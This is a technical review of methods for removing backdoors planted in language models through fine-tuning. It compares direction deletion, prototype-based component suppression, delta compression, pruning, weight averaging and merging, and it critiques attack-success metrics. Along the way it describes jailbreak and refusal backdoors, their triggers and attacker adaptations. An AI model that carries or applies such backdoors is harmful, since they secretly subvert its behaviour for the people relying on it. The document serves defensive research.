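Two further experiments in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* keep the number of deleted directions constant or nearly constant. In one, the developers applied plain deletion to the same layers each time and changed only the tokens from which they estimated d.

| Tokens used to estimate d | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
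| First response token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Last prompt token and first response token | 100.0% | 30.5% |

Each row of the table shows the effect of deleting one direction per layer. In Gemma, the effect ranges from removing the backdoor almost completely to changing nothing. The developers infer that the backdoor acts throughout the response rather than at a single position. The test is also a control, because it shows that deleting an arbitrary direction does not disable the backdoor, even if that direction is related to the trigger.

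The other experiment varied the layers. It used one Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger.

| Layers edited | ASR | Capability lost | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3% | 0.21% | +5.8 points |
| 1–22 | 0% | 3.45% | +2.5 points |
| All 34 | 0% | 4.05% | +2.1 points |

Editing layers 1 to 22 removes 22 directions, and editing layers 12 to 34 removes 23. Editing the early set reduces capability about 16 times as much as editing the later set, and nearly as much as editing every layer. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from layers 1 to 11, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that simplifying early layers does more damage.

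This does not prove that the layer-wise setting is better. Editing every layer removed the last 3 percentage points of ASR (6 of 200 prompts) and raised harmful responses by less, so a defender who cares most about safety could reasonably prefer it. The experiment also lacks a milder uniform edit, such as W′ = (I − β d dᵀ)W in every layer with β below 1. That edit might match the layer-wise one on capability, and only then would the two ASRs be comparable.

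### Matching components to a prototype

NEEDLE requires the trigger. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form* (February 2026), instead uses an estimate of what backdoors look like in general. The defender fine-tunes the clean base model on a public dataset twice with the same settings, once with a planted backdoor and once without, and subtracts the clean weights from the backdoored ones. The difference approximates the backdoor alone, because the ordinary learning cancels out. *Plato's Form* repeats this for 50 simulated backdoors per dataset and averages each dataset's differences into a prototype. The defender then picks the prototype p that is most similar to w, the suspicious model's fine-tuning update.

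The boundary layer comes from comparing the two layer by layer:

s_l = |cos(w_l, p_l)|.

The developers found that this score stays fairly flat in the lowest layers and then jumps. The boundary is the first layer where the score is well above the average of the lowest layers and has also risen sharply from the layer before. Both differences are measured in standard deviations of the lowest layers' scores. For illustration, suppose the first four layers score 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12, so their average is 0.11 and their standard deviation 0.01. If the rule requires a score three standard deviations above the average and two above the previous layer, a score of 0.13 in layer 5 is too low, but a score of 0.20 in layer 6 passes both tests. ProtoPurify then edits layer 6 and every layer above it.

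Within those layers, it applies the SVD to the update of each weight matrix, ΔW = λ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + λ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …, and scores each component by its overlap with the corresponding part ΔP of the prototype:

cᵢ = |⟨ΔP, aᵢbᵢᵀ⟩|.

Here ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. For each component with an unusually high score, ProtoPurify multiplies the strength λᵢ by 1 − α, where α is between 0.9 and 1. It leaves the others unchanged. The choice of components does not depend on their strength, so the method can suppress a strong component and keep a weak one.

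The developers tested ProtoPurify on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with four attacks on each of five text-classification datasets, and averaged the results over these 20 backdoors for each model. They always left out the prototype built from the dataset under test.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.2% | 10.1% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
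| Mistral-7B | 93.8% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |

The main claim, an ASR below 10%, holds for only 16 of these 40 backdoors, and the highest ASR is 33%. ProtoPurify did better on chat data, where it used prototypes from the classification tasks and reduced the ASR of three backdoors in each model from 60–100% to 6–9%. It lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor by 1.6 and 2.6 points on two datasets.

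### How much the boundary layer matters

The developers varied the boundary on two datasets with Llama-3-8B. Moving it deeper protects more layers from editing, which raised both accuracy and the ASR. Their rule chose layer 4 on one dataset, where the ASR was 6.3% and accuracy was 90.2%, and layer 6 on the other, where the ASR was 4.4% and accuracy was 89.1%. They plot the trade-off as a curve and give exact numbers only for the chosen layers, so they don't quantify the advantage over editing all layers.

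That advantage is probably modest, because the chosen boundaries exclude few layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a boundary at layer 4 or 6 means editing 29 or 27 of them. In practice, ProtoPurify is close to a uniform setting that skips the first few layers. NEEDLE, by comparison, skips about a third of Gemma's layers.

The choice of direction made a much larger difference, even when the layers stayed the same. When the developers built the prototype without subtracting the clean model, it contained ordinary learning as well as the backdoor. On film reviews, this raised the average ASR after the defence from 10% to 58%. On a dataset of emotions, two of the four ASRs fell to zero, but accuracy on clean text fell to 24% or less in all four cases. Averaging the simulated backdoors also worked better than using their main direction of variation, since the latter left an ASR of about 17%.

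The type of block may matter too. The developers measured the average overlap score in clean models and in models poisoned by one kind of attack. The attack raised the score by 0.107 in MLPs but by only 0.004 in attention blocks. They suggest suppressing MLPs more strongly than attention blocks but did not test this. The overall rise, 0.049, is smaller than the spread of the clean models' scores, 0.147, so the score can't reliably detect this kind of backdoor.

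ProtoPurify also depends on the defender simulating the right kind of attack. With a pool of just ten simulated backdoors chosen at random, it left an ASR of 24% to 37%, compared with 5% to 12% when the ten used the same types of trigger as the real attack. However, the simulated triggers don't have to match the real one exactly, because ProtoPurify reduced the success of VPI, whose trigger is a topic, with a pool that contained only triggers inserted at the start, at the end or at random positions.

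An attacker who knew the method gained little from strengthening the backdoor's components in advance. Strengthening them by 20% left an average ASR of 8% to 11% after the defence, and strengthening them by 50% cut the model's accuracy to 48%. The developers did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to point away from the prototype.

### What the defender needs to know

| Method | Trigger | Data | Other models |
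|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-2 substitutes (Lamparth and Reuel) | Must occur in the sample text, but the defender need not know what it is | Triggered and ordinary text | None |
| *Clean & Compact* (image classifiers) | Not needed | None | None |
| NEEDLE | The trigger and where it goes in the prompt | Ordinary prompts, and harmful requests that the model refuses or answers | A classifier that labels refusals |
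| ProtoPurify | Not needed | Public datasets for the simulated attacks | The clean base model and many simulated backdoored models |

The methods that don't need the trigger each rely on an assumption that the defender can't check on the model being defended. Phan and colleagues assume that the trigger sits in unusually strong components, and ProtoPurify depends on the unknown backdoor resembling simulated ones.

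NEEDLE makes neither assumption, but it is intended to follow a tool that does the hard part, finding the trigger, such as the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Its developers supplied the exact trigger in every test, and an approximate one might yield a less accurate direction. The token experiment shows how much that could weaken the defence. The developers also leave open whether a model can relearn the backdoor, and the one in Fu and Gao's small model came back quickly after a similar deletion.

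## Compressing only the fine-tuning update

ProtoPurify edits only the fine-tuning update, but it needs many simulated backdoors to decide which parts to edit. A simpler defence compresses the whole update without looking for the backdoor. The fine-tuned weights are

W = W_base + ΔW,

where ΔW is the fine-tuning update, including any backdoor that the attacker planted at that stage. The defender replaces ΔW with a compressed version, ΔW′, and runs the model with W_base + ΔW′.

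Compressing only the update preserves general ability because the base model learned nearly all of it before fine-tuning. Even the harshest setting, ΔW′ = 0, leaves a working base model. In the earlier toy example, shrinking the whole matrix enough to disable the trigger also shrank the useful entries, 4 and 1, by a quarter. Suppose instead that the base model already had the 4 and the 1, and that fine-tuning added 0.4 to the trigger entry and 0.2 to the entry of 1. Multiplying only the update by 0.75 disables the trigger just as well and leaves useful entries of 4 and 1.15.

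When only the update is compressed, the damage is to whatever useful skill the fine-tuning added. Defenders should therefore compare the model with the compressed update to the base model as well as to the poisoned model. If it is no better at the new skill than the base model, they might as well delete the update.

The approach fails when the defender has no clean base model. Even deleting the whole update might not disable triggers learned in pretraining, such as Gaperon's. If a publisher releases a fine-tuned model without naming its base, the defender cannot calculate ΔW.

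### One bit for each change

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, made an early test of this idea on four chat models that are now several generations old: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. They used BitDelta, a method for saving memory when a company serves many fine-tuned versions of one base model. It records only whether each weight went up or down:

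ΔW′ = γ · sign(ΔW).

The scale γ is a single number that starts as the average size of the changes in the matrix. A short calibration then adjusts it until the compressed model's outputs are close to those of the fine-tuned model.

Suppose fine-tuning changed four weights by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average size is 0.3, so before calibration the compressed changes are 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The largest change shrinks to a third of its size and the small ones triple. This could disable a backdoor that depends on a few unusually large changes, but it preserves one that depends on many small changes that all push the same way, because compression keeps their signs.

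Liu, Sun and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor by fine-tuning every weight. For the harmful kind, they trained on 100 harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger and had harmful answers, plus 100 harmful requests without the trigger that had safe answers. For the targeted kind, they trained on 100 ordinary instructions that contained the trigger "sesquipedalian symphony" and had answers beginning "This answer has been watermarked", plus 100 normal examples. They tested each model on 100 new prompts.

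The whole fine-tuned model was also quantised with two standard methods, int8 (8-bit integers) and GPTQ, which corrects for rounding errors. Only the 1-bit method compresses the update alone. This table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the longest training run for each model.

| Model and planted behaviour | Fine-tuned | GPTQ | int8 | 1-bit update | No trigger: fine-tuned | No trigger: 1-bit update |
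|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, harmful | 47% | 49% | 47% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, harmful | 65% | 66% | 65% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful | 66% | 66% | 65% | 64% | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful | 76% | 77% | 75% | 16% | 84% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B, targeted | 95% | 94% | 94% | 9% | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-2-13B, targeted | 62% | 62% | 61% | 13% | 39% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, targeted | 83% | 86% | 83% | 34% | 60% | 54% |
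| Qwen2-7B, targeted | 32% | 32% | 29% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

Quantising the whole model had almost no effect, as with INT4 in BackdoorLLM. Compressing only the fine-tuning update nearly eliminated both backdoors in the Llama models but did not affect the harmful backdoor in Mistral.

### What 64.46% and 90.53% measure

The paper's two headline figures for backdoors both come from Llama-2-7B, and they measure different things. The 64.46% "security gain" on the harmful backdoor is the relative fall in a harmfulness score. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the average fell from 2.87 to 1.02:

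(2.87 − 1.02) / 2.87 = 64.46%.

The scale starts at 1, so a score of 2.87 can fall by at most 65.2%, and the defence did about as well as possible on this measure. The ASR, the share of answers rated 3 or higher, fell from 47% to 0%.

The 90.53% on the targeted backdoor is the relative fall in attack success rate, which dropped 86 percentage points, from 95% to 9%. Both figures are the best results for that model, and the corresponding figures for Mistral are 19.1% and 59.04%.

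The last two columns of the table also show that some of these models barely had a backdoor. The fine-tuned Qwen model answered 84% of harmful requests without the trigger and 76% with it. The Llama-2-7B model with the targeted backdoor inserted the watermark sentence into 54% of its ordinary answers. Compressing the update to 1 bit removed much of what these models had learned in fine-tuning, only part of which depended on a trigger.

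Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results on Mistral to its reliance on a fixed system prompt for safety, which fine-tuning easily overrides. The original Mistral model already gave harmful answers to 37% of similar requests, so there were fewer refusals to restore. But 64% is well above that, so the compressed update kept some of the harmful training.

They also looked at which words the middle layers of Llama-2-7B favoured on harmful requests. In the base model, refusal words became more common with depth. These words were rarer after ordinary harmful fine-tuning and common again with the 1-bit update. This fits the explanation that compression restores the base model's refusals, but the results would look much the same if the 1-bit update were too crude to have much effect.

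### The utility cost

Utility here means accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. On the models with harmful backdoors, the 1-bit update lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 59.2% for Llama-2-7B and from 68.3% to 59.4% for Llama-2-13B. Mistral and Qwen lost less than two points. The paper's "under 10%" loss for Llama-2-7B is relative, like the security gains.

A second experiment shows more directly what the defence does to useful fine-tuning. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained each model on TriviaQA itself and then compressed the update. These are the accuracies after three passes through the data:

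| Model | Original model | Fine-tuned | 1-bit update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.2% | 55.7% | 61.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1% | 54.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.9% | 65.3% | 63.5% |

Compression improved Llama-2-7B, but the paper does not explain why. Llama-2-13B kept only about a quarter of its 12-point gain, partly because the compressed model's outputs sometimes exceeded the range of numbers the computer could represent. Mistral and Qwen gained little from fine-tuning. With the 1-bit update they scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning, so deleting the update would have been at least as good for accuracy.

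Using more bits recovers the lost skill. The researchers approximated higher precision by repeating the 1-bit step on the remaining error. In the four-weight example, the errors after the first step are −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, which again have an average size of 0.3. A second 1-bit correction makes the total changes 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, so the largest change is now two-thirds of its original size instead of one-third. On Llama-2-13B, using two or three bits brought TriviaQA accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning and raised the ASRs slightly. Two or three bits is probably a better setting than one, but the researchers tested it on only one model.

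Every layer received the same number of bits. The scale γ can differ between matrices, but it follows the size of the update and does not depend on where the backdoor is.

### Pruning half of an adapter

LoRA adapters make it easy to compress an update, because they store it separately from the base model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* includes a pruning baseline that sets the smallest half of an adapter's parameters to zero. Its 4-bit baseline instead rounds all the weights, including those of the base model.

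The researchers planted jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training it on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. Each table cell shows the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the MT-Bench score.

| Trigger | No defence | Adapter pruned by 50% | 4-bit, whole model | Dummy backdoor |
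|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 5.30 | 74.8% / 5.49 | 82.8% / 5.12 | 1.0% / 5.44 |
| Style | 92.9% / 5.21 | 91.9% / 5.03 | 87.9% / 4.91 | 7.1% / 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 5.04 | 70.7% / 5.31 | 68.7% / 4.84 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

Pruning the adapter did not harm general ability, but it hardly weakened the backdoors. The test set had 99 harmful prompts and the researchers ran each experiment once, so the three reductions amount to nine, one and seven prompts. The paper's own defence, shown in the last column, plants a second backdoor and trains it away, and it worked far better.

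If the entries of a matrix follow a bell curve, the smaller half hold only about 7% of the sum of their squares, so pruning 50% of the entries barely changes the matrix. Keeping only the signs, with the best single scale, loses about 36%, and magnitude pruning would have to remove about 80% of the entries to lose as much. Pruning also preserves large changes, whereas the 1-bit method gives every change the same magnitude. Either difference could explain why the 1-bit update worked better on the Llama models, though the two studies used different models and attacks.

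Removing the entire adapter would remove any backdoor it contains. The ASR must therefore fall somewhere between 50% and 100% sparsity, and a defender needs to know whether the useful skill disappears first. This baseline can't show that because it tests only one strength.

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, report similarly poor results for pruning. They trained adapters of rank 32 on school maths problems, with 5% of the data poisoned by one of the five BackdoorLLM attacks. Their pruning baseline raised the average ASR from 76.8% to 80.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 73.7% to 75.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and lowered it from 78.2% to 75.8% on Mistral-7B.

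### Averaging as shrinkage

A defender who has several poisoned models can shrink each backdoor by averaging their weights. Suppose three models start from the same base and learn the same task, but each has a different backdoor. Write the weights of model i as

Wᵢ = W_base + S + Dᵢ,

where S is the change that all three models share and Dᵢ is the change that only model i has, including its backdoor. The average is

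(W₁ + W₂ + W₃) / 3 = W_base + S + D₁/3 + D₂/3 + D₃/3.

The base weights and the shared learning keep their full strength, while each planted change shrinks to a third of its size. The defender doesn't need the base model or need to know which part of the update is the backdoor. In the toy example, a trigger entry of 0.4 falls to 0.13, below the firing threshold of 0.3. A trigger entry of 1.2 falls only to 0.4, so that backdoor still fires.

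Averaging also preserves anything harmful that the models share. If all three had the same backdoor, for example because they came from a poisoned base, the average would contain it at full strength. An attacker can also design a backdoor that takes effect when someone merges the poisoned model with others, as in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026).

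Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested averaging on BERT models that classify film reviews. They planted a different backdoor in each of five copies and averaged the copies in several combinations. This table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each trigger.

| Models averaged | Share of each planted change left | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | BITE | Average |
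|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model alone | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 81.5% | 95.0% |
| One poisoned, one clean | 1/2 | 59.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 66.1% | 58.0% | 51.3% |
| All five poisoned | 1/5 | 17.3% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 37.2% | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| Five poisoned, one clean | 1/6 | 12.7% | 3.9% | 19.2% | 32.0% | 47.5% | 23.1% |
| Clean model alone | 0 | 8.6% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 41.4% | 18.4% |

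The ASR falls as each poisoned model's share of the mixture shrinks, in line with the formula. Averaging five poisoned models produced a safer model than averaging one poisoned model with one clean one, because it diluted each backdoor more. Most of the ASR that remains in the last two mixtures is the error rate of a clean model on strange or rewritten reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% throughout. The five models had different triggers but the same ordinary training task, which favours averaging, and few defenders will have five such models.

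### The Anti-BAD challenge

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a competition at the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML), tested averaging under harder conditions. It had two tasks each in text generation, classification and multilingual classification. For each task, the organisers supplied three poisoned models with the same architecture. According to the challenge's *Call for Participation*, they had poisoned each model with a different, undisclosed method. Teams had no training data, triggers or clean reference models, and their code had to finish within 24 hours on a single graphics processor. The organisers provided averaging as the baseline.

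The score for each task is the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation:

score = √(utility × mitigation).

If mitigation is 100% minus the ASR, a model with perfect utility and an ASR of 100% scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. A model that refuses every input also scores close to 0. The overall score is the average of the six task scores.

| Entry | Overall | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Classification 1 | Classification 2 | Multilingual 1 | Multilingual 2 |
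|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT (1st) | 90.98 | 90.86 | 92.43 | 95.49 | 95.83 | 95.08 | 76.21 |
| UNIST (2nd) | 87.07 | 91.29 | 92.79 | 87.26 | 87.64 | 95.11 | 68.33 |
| ptrcklv (3rd) | 86.76 | 89.69 | 93.64 | 83.90 | 91.69 | 94.30 | 67.32 |
| Model trained on clean data | 87.45 | 87.29 | 89.44 | 88.15 | 91.86 | 96.82 | 71.14 |
| Averaging baseline | 81.15 | 91.20 | 92.87 | 75.73 | 75.20 | 89.47 | 62.44 |

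In text generation, averaging alone did about as well as the teams' best methods. It outscored the winning team on both tasks and came within one point of the best entry on each. It also outscored the model trained on clean data, perhaps because averaging several models often improves ordinary performance. The score combines utility and mitigation, so we can't tell from it which of them made the difference.

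In classification, the winner was about 20 points ahead of averaging on each task. This may be because a small change is enough to flip a classifier's label, so the third of each planted change that remains after averaging could still trigger the backdoor. Alternatively, the three backdoors in a task might have targeted the same label, so that their updates partly overlapped and averaging preserved the overlap. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

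The results also depended heavily on which models the organisers supplied. In the development phase, which used different poisoned models, averaging scored 89.86 and 88.26 on the two classification tasks. This was slightly below the clean models on the first task and about seven points below on the second. A defender who tuned a method on those models could easily have been overconfident about how it would perform on the next set.

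### What the finalists did

The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* required the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report to the organisers. Only the second-placed team, from the South Korean university UNIST, seems to have described its method publicly, and only in outline.

For text generation, the team first quantised the models, hoping that the small rounding errors would disrupt the backdoors. It then merged the models with a "consensus" rule that keeps only the information they share. This rule is stricter than plain averaging, which leaves a third of each unshared change in place. The combination scored 0.09 points higher than plain averaging on the first generation task and 0.08 lower on the second, so these scores show no detectable benefit from quantisation and consensus merging.

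For classification and multilingual tasks, the UNIST team compared poisoned models with clean ones, looked for abnormal changes in the parameters and reduced their influence. The organisers supplied no clean models, so the team presumably used the public base models. It also filtered suspicious words from the input and corrected the model's overconfidence in its answers. These entries beat averaging by about 12 points on both classification tasks. However, word filtering acts on the input rather than the parameters, and UNIST does not report how much each step contributed.

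UNIST does not describe varying the treatment by layer. The winning method might do so, but there is no public account of it, so the competition provides no evidence for or against layer-wise settings.

### Mixing in a cleanly trained model

Few defenders have three poisoned models for the same task. *Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), proposes making a clean model to mix with the poisoned one. In their scenario, a customer sends training data to an outside company and receives a poisoned model back. The customer still has the data and the original pretrained model, and uses 5% to 10% of the examples to train a clean LoRA adapter.

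The customer then merges the two models with a formula called spherical interpolation:

W′ = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · W_poisoned + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · W_clean.

The value t sets the clean model's share of the merge, and φ is the angle between the two sets of weights. Two models fine-tuned from the same base have very similar weights, so φ is usually small and the formula is close to an ordinary weighted average. For example, when φ = 0.1 radians and t = 0.5, both factors are 0.5006. The merge therefore shrinks the planted change to about 1 − t of its size.

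Lethe also picks out keywords in every prompt and appends their dictionary definitions to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The main tests covered two text-classification datasets and five attacks, most of which edit the model's weights directly. For each model, the table averages the published results over the ten dataset-attack pairs. Each cell shows the ASR, then accuracy on clean inputs.

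| Model | No defence | Wanda pruning | Clean fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 79.7% / 79.3% | 75.4% / 78.9% | 27.1% / 89.7% | 1.3% / 82.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.9% / 78.8% | 63.6% / 83.7% | 23.1% / 92.2% | 3.3% / 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 91.8% / 79.7% | 53.6% / 78.6% | 29.1% / 90.6% | 2.9% / 83.6% |

Lethe had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on all three models and improved accuracy compared with the poisoned models. Accuracy was about seven points higher with clean fine-tuning than with Lethe, and fine-tuning worked well against most attacks. Its average ASR was high largely because of one attack, CBA, which spreads its trigger words over different parts of the prompt and still worked every time on Llama-2 after fine-tuning. Lethe reduced CBA's ASR on Llama-2 to 3.1% on one dataset and 6.6% on the other.

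In open-ended chat, the hardest attack to defend against was DTBA, which spreads its trigger over several turns. Lethe reduced its ASR to 9.5% on GPT2-XL, 8.0% on Llama-2 and 16.0% on DeepSeek-R1. The ASRs of the other two chat attacks fell below 4%.

Dilution alone may not account for these results. When Arora and colleagues merged one poisoned BERT with one clean one, which halved the planted change, the attack success rate still averaged 51%. Lethe's much lower rates could come from a larger share of the clean model, from the added definitions or from the different attacks.

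The comparison also leaves out the clean adapter on its own. A customer who has trained it already has a model that never contained the backdoor, so merging is worthwhile only if the poisoned model learned something useful from the full dataset that the clean adapter missed. The gain in clean accuracy from merging would measure this.

Chen and colleagues considered passthrough, a layer-wise merging method that takes some layers whole from the poisoned model and the rest from the clean one. This amounts to deleting the poisoned update in chosen layers and keeping it in the others. They made spherical interpolation their default because finding the best combination of layers would take much more exploration.

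### Choosing layers when the base is clean

Huo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on layers in this setting, although their defence steers activations instead of compressing weights, leaving both the base model and the adapter unchanged. For the clean base model and the model with the suspicious adapter, they compute a refusal direction in each layer, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. As the model generates its answer, they push its activations along the base model's refusal direction, with a smaller push to adjust for the adapter's changes.

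The experiments varied which layers of Llama-3-8B were steered and tested two backdoors, one triggered by a single word and the other by a topic phrase. Each table cell shows the attack success rate (ASR), followed by accuracy on maths problems.

| Layers steered | Single word | Topic phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% / 71.3% | 77.8% / 71.7% |
| Early | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |
| Middle | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
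| Late-middle | 1.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 2.0% |
| Last 8 | 22.2% / 72.3% | 55.5% / 68.7% |
| Last 6 | 42.4% / 71.3% | 62.6% / 68.7% |
| Last 4 | 63.6% / 71.0% | 66.7% / 67.7% |
| All | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

Steering destroyed the model's ability everywhere except in the late layers, so the ASRs in the other rows are weak evidence about the backdoor. BackdoorLLM's scoring, which Huo and colleagues follow, counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, so the 100% figures may come from gibberish. The 0% figures could come from a model that refuses everything.

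The result resembles the one from Fu and Gao's adapter, where editing late layers weakened the backdoor and editing early ones made it worse. But Huo and colleagues used the same absolute steering strength in every layer, which may be much more disruptive in early layers, where activations are often smaller. Weaker steering in all 32 layers might have preserved the model's accuracy, but they did not report testing this. Widening the late window from four layers to eight steadily lowered the ASR without reducing accuracy, so the total amount of steering matters as well as its position.

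The corresponding experiment for compression would multiply the update in each layer l by its own factor, αₗ, and compare the result with using one factor for all layers when both methods lose the same amount of the fine-tuned skill. It needs only a clean base model and a poisoned adapter. Setting every factor to 0 gives the clean base and setting every factor to 1 gives the full poisoned model, which serve as reference points.

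## How compression changes refusals

An experiment that uses a separate shrinkage factor for each layer would need a metric that distinguishes a repaired model from a damaged one. Attack success rate (ASR) alone can't do that, and how misleading it is depends on the backdoor the attacker planted and on what researchers count as a successful attack.

### Three kinds of damage, two kinds of backdoor

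The simplest way to count successful jailbreak backdoor attacks is to search each answer for refusal phrases. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which describes a detector for triggered inputs, uses this method in some tests, with a list that includes "As a language model". Nonsense counts as a successful attack if it contains none of the listed phrases, whereas a judge that checks for harmful content counts it as a failed one.

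For a refusal backdoor, researchers can count only the exact sentence that the attacker planted, or a refusal in any words. This table shows how ASR moves under each rule:

| After compression, the model | Jailbreak backdoor, refusal phrases | Jailbreak backdoor, harm judge | Refusal backdoor, exact sentence | Refusal backdoor, any refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes nonsense | rises | falls | falls | falls |
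| refuses everything, in new words | falls, if the list covers them | falls | falls | rises |
| refuses nothing | rises | rises | falls | falls |

The model is worse in all twelve cells, yet the ASR falls in eight of them.

### Refusals that one fixed sentence misses

In a forum post, an independent researcher reported measuring the exact-sentence problem by repeating two published removal methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the planted reply was "I am sorry. I can not help with that." One method deletes the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor, and the other subtracts a "backdoor vector" from one layer's activations. The original scoring counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the planted sentence.

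Deleting 32 heads from the Llama model cut the attack success rate (ASR) from almost 100% to 65% when only the exact refusal sentence counted, but the ASR was about 99% when refusals in any words counted. Of the 256 replies, 58 were variations that began with "We are sorry". Subtracting the vector at layer 20 brought the exact-sentence ASR below 5%, but 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

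The researcher then had another language model sort every reply into good, strange, wrong or refused. On 280 replies checked by hand, this judge was right about 95% of the time, roughly as often as the researcher. The new measure is

behavioural ASR = 1 − (good replies to triggered prompts after the defence) / (good replies expected without the trigger).

After the vector method, 30.5% of Llama's replies were good, against an expected 65.6%, so its behavioural ASR was still 54%. Qwen's was 72%. By this measure, the method removed 46% of the backdoor from Llama and 28% from Qwen, compared with the 95% and 75% it had appeared to remove.

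Those figures come from the best layer under the new measure, which differs from the best layer under the old one. For Llama, exact-sentence ASR was lowest at layer 20, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good replies. This implies that only about 3% of replies at layer 20 were good, and that the behavioural ASR there was roughly 95%. Choosing the layer with the lowest exact-sentence ASR would therefore have restored almost no good replies.

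Deleting heads also made both models refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger. Qwen's replies to ordinary prompts got worse from the second deleted head onwards.

Behavioural ASR mixes the effect of the backdoor with general damage from compression. Suppose a model gives good replies to 70% of clean prompts before compression, and to 35% of both clean and triggered prompts afterwards. The behavioural ASR is 50% if the baseline is the original model's 70%, but zero if the baseline is the compressed model's 35% on clean prompts, because the trigger no longer makes any difference. Both numbers are useful, since the first measures the total harm and the second measures the harm from the backdoor.

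### Pruning a model that has no backdoor

Compression also changes refusals in clean models, and researchers testing it as a defence need to know by how much. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They tested it on 420 harmful inputs, each with a matching harmless one. A language model judged whether each response refused the request and, separately, whether it made sense. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

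| Compression | Coherent refusal | Incoherent | Coherent harmful answer | Refusals among coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 37.5% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36.4% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28.2% |
| NF4 (4-bit) | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 34.6% |

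Wanda at 50% damaged the model most and produced the fewest harmful answers. It would rank as the safest setting if a study reported only harmful answers, even though the model had lost almost half of its genuine refusals.

Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp change between 30% and 50% sparsity. The last column suggests that the sharp change was in incoherence, which rose from 3.8% to 22.0%. Among coherent responses, refusals declined fairly steadily from the start. NF4 quantisation kept more refusals than Wanda at 30% or 50% sparsity but slightly fewer than at 10% or 20%. LLaVA already complied with 61% of the harmful inputs before any compression.

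### Protecting the parts that matter for refusal

If refusal depended on a few layers, layer-wise compression could spare them. Elluru and colleagues used activation patching to look for such layers and components. They copied activations from each harmless input into the run on the matching harmful input to see which components affected refusal most. These were the projector (which passes image information to the language model), several attention blocks in layers 13 to 16, and the MLPs in layers 17 and 19.

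Pruning half the weights in only the 30 highest-ranked components lowered the rate of genuine refusals to 32.5%. Pruning ten random sets of 30 components gave an average of 32.6%, so the supposedly safety-critical components mattered no more than others. Pruning only the remaining 51 components lowered the rate to 27.7%, and pruning the whole model lowered it to 22.0%. The rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points per component in each case, which suggests that the amount of pruning mattered more than its location. The projector was an exception, because pruning it alone lowered the rate by about three points.

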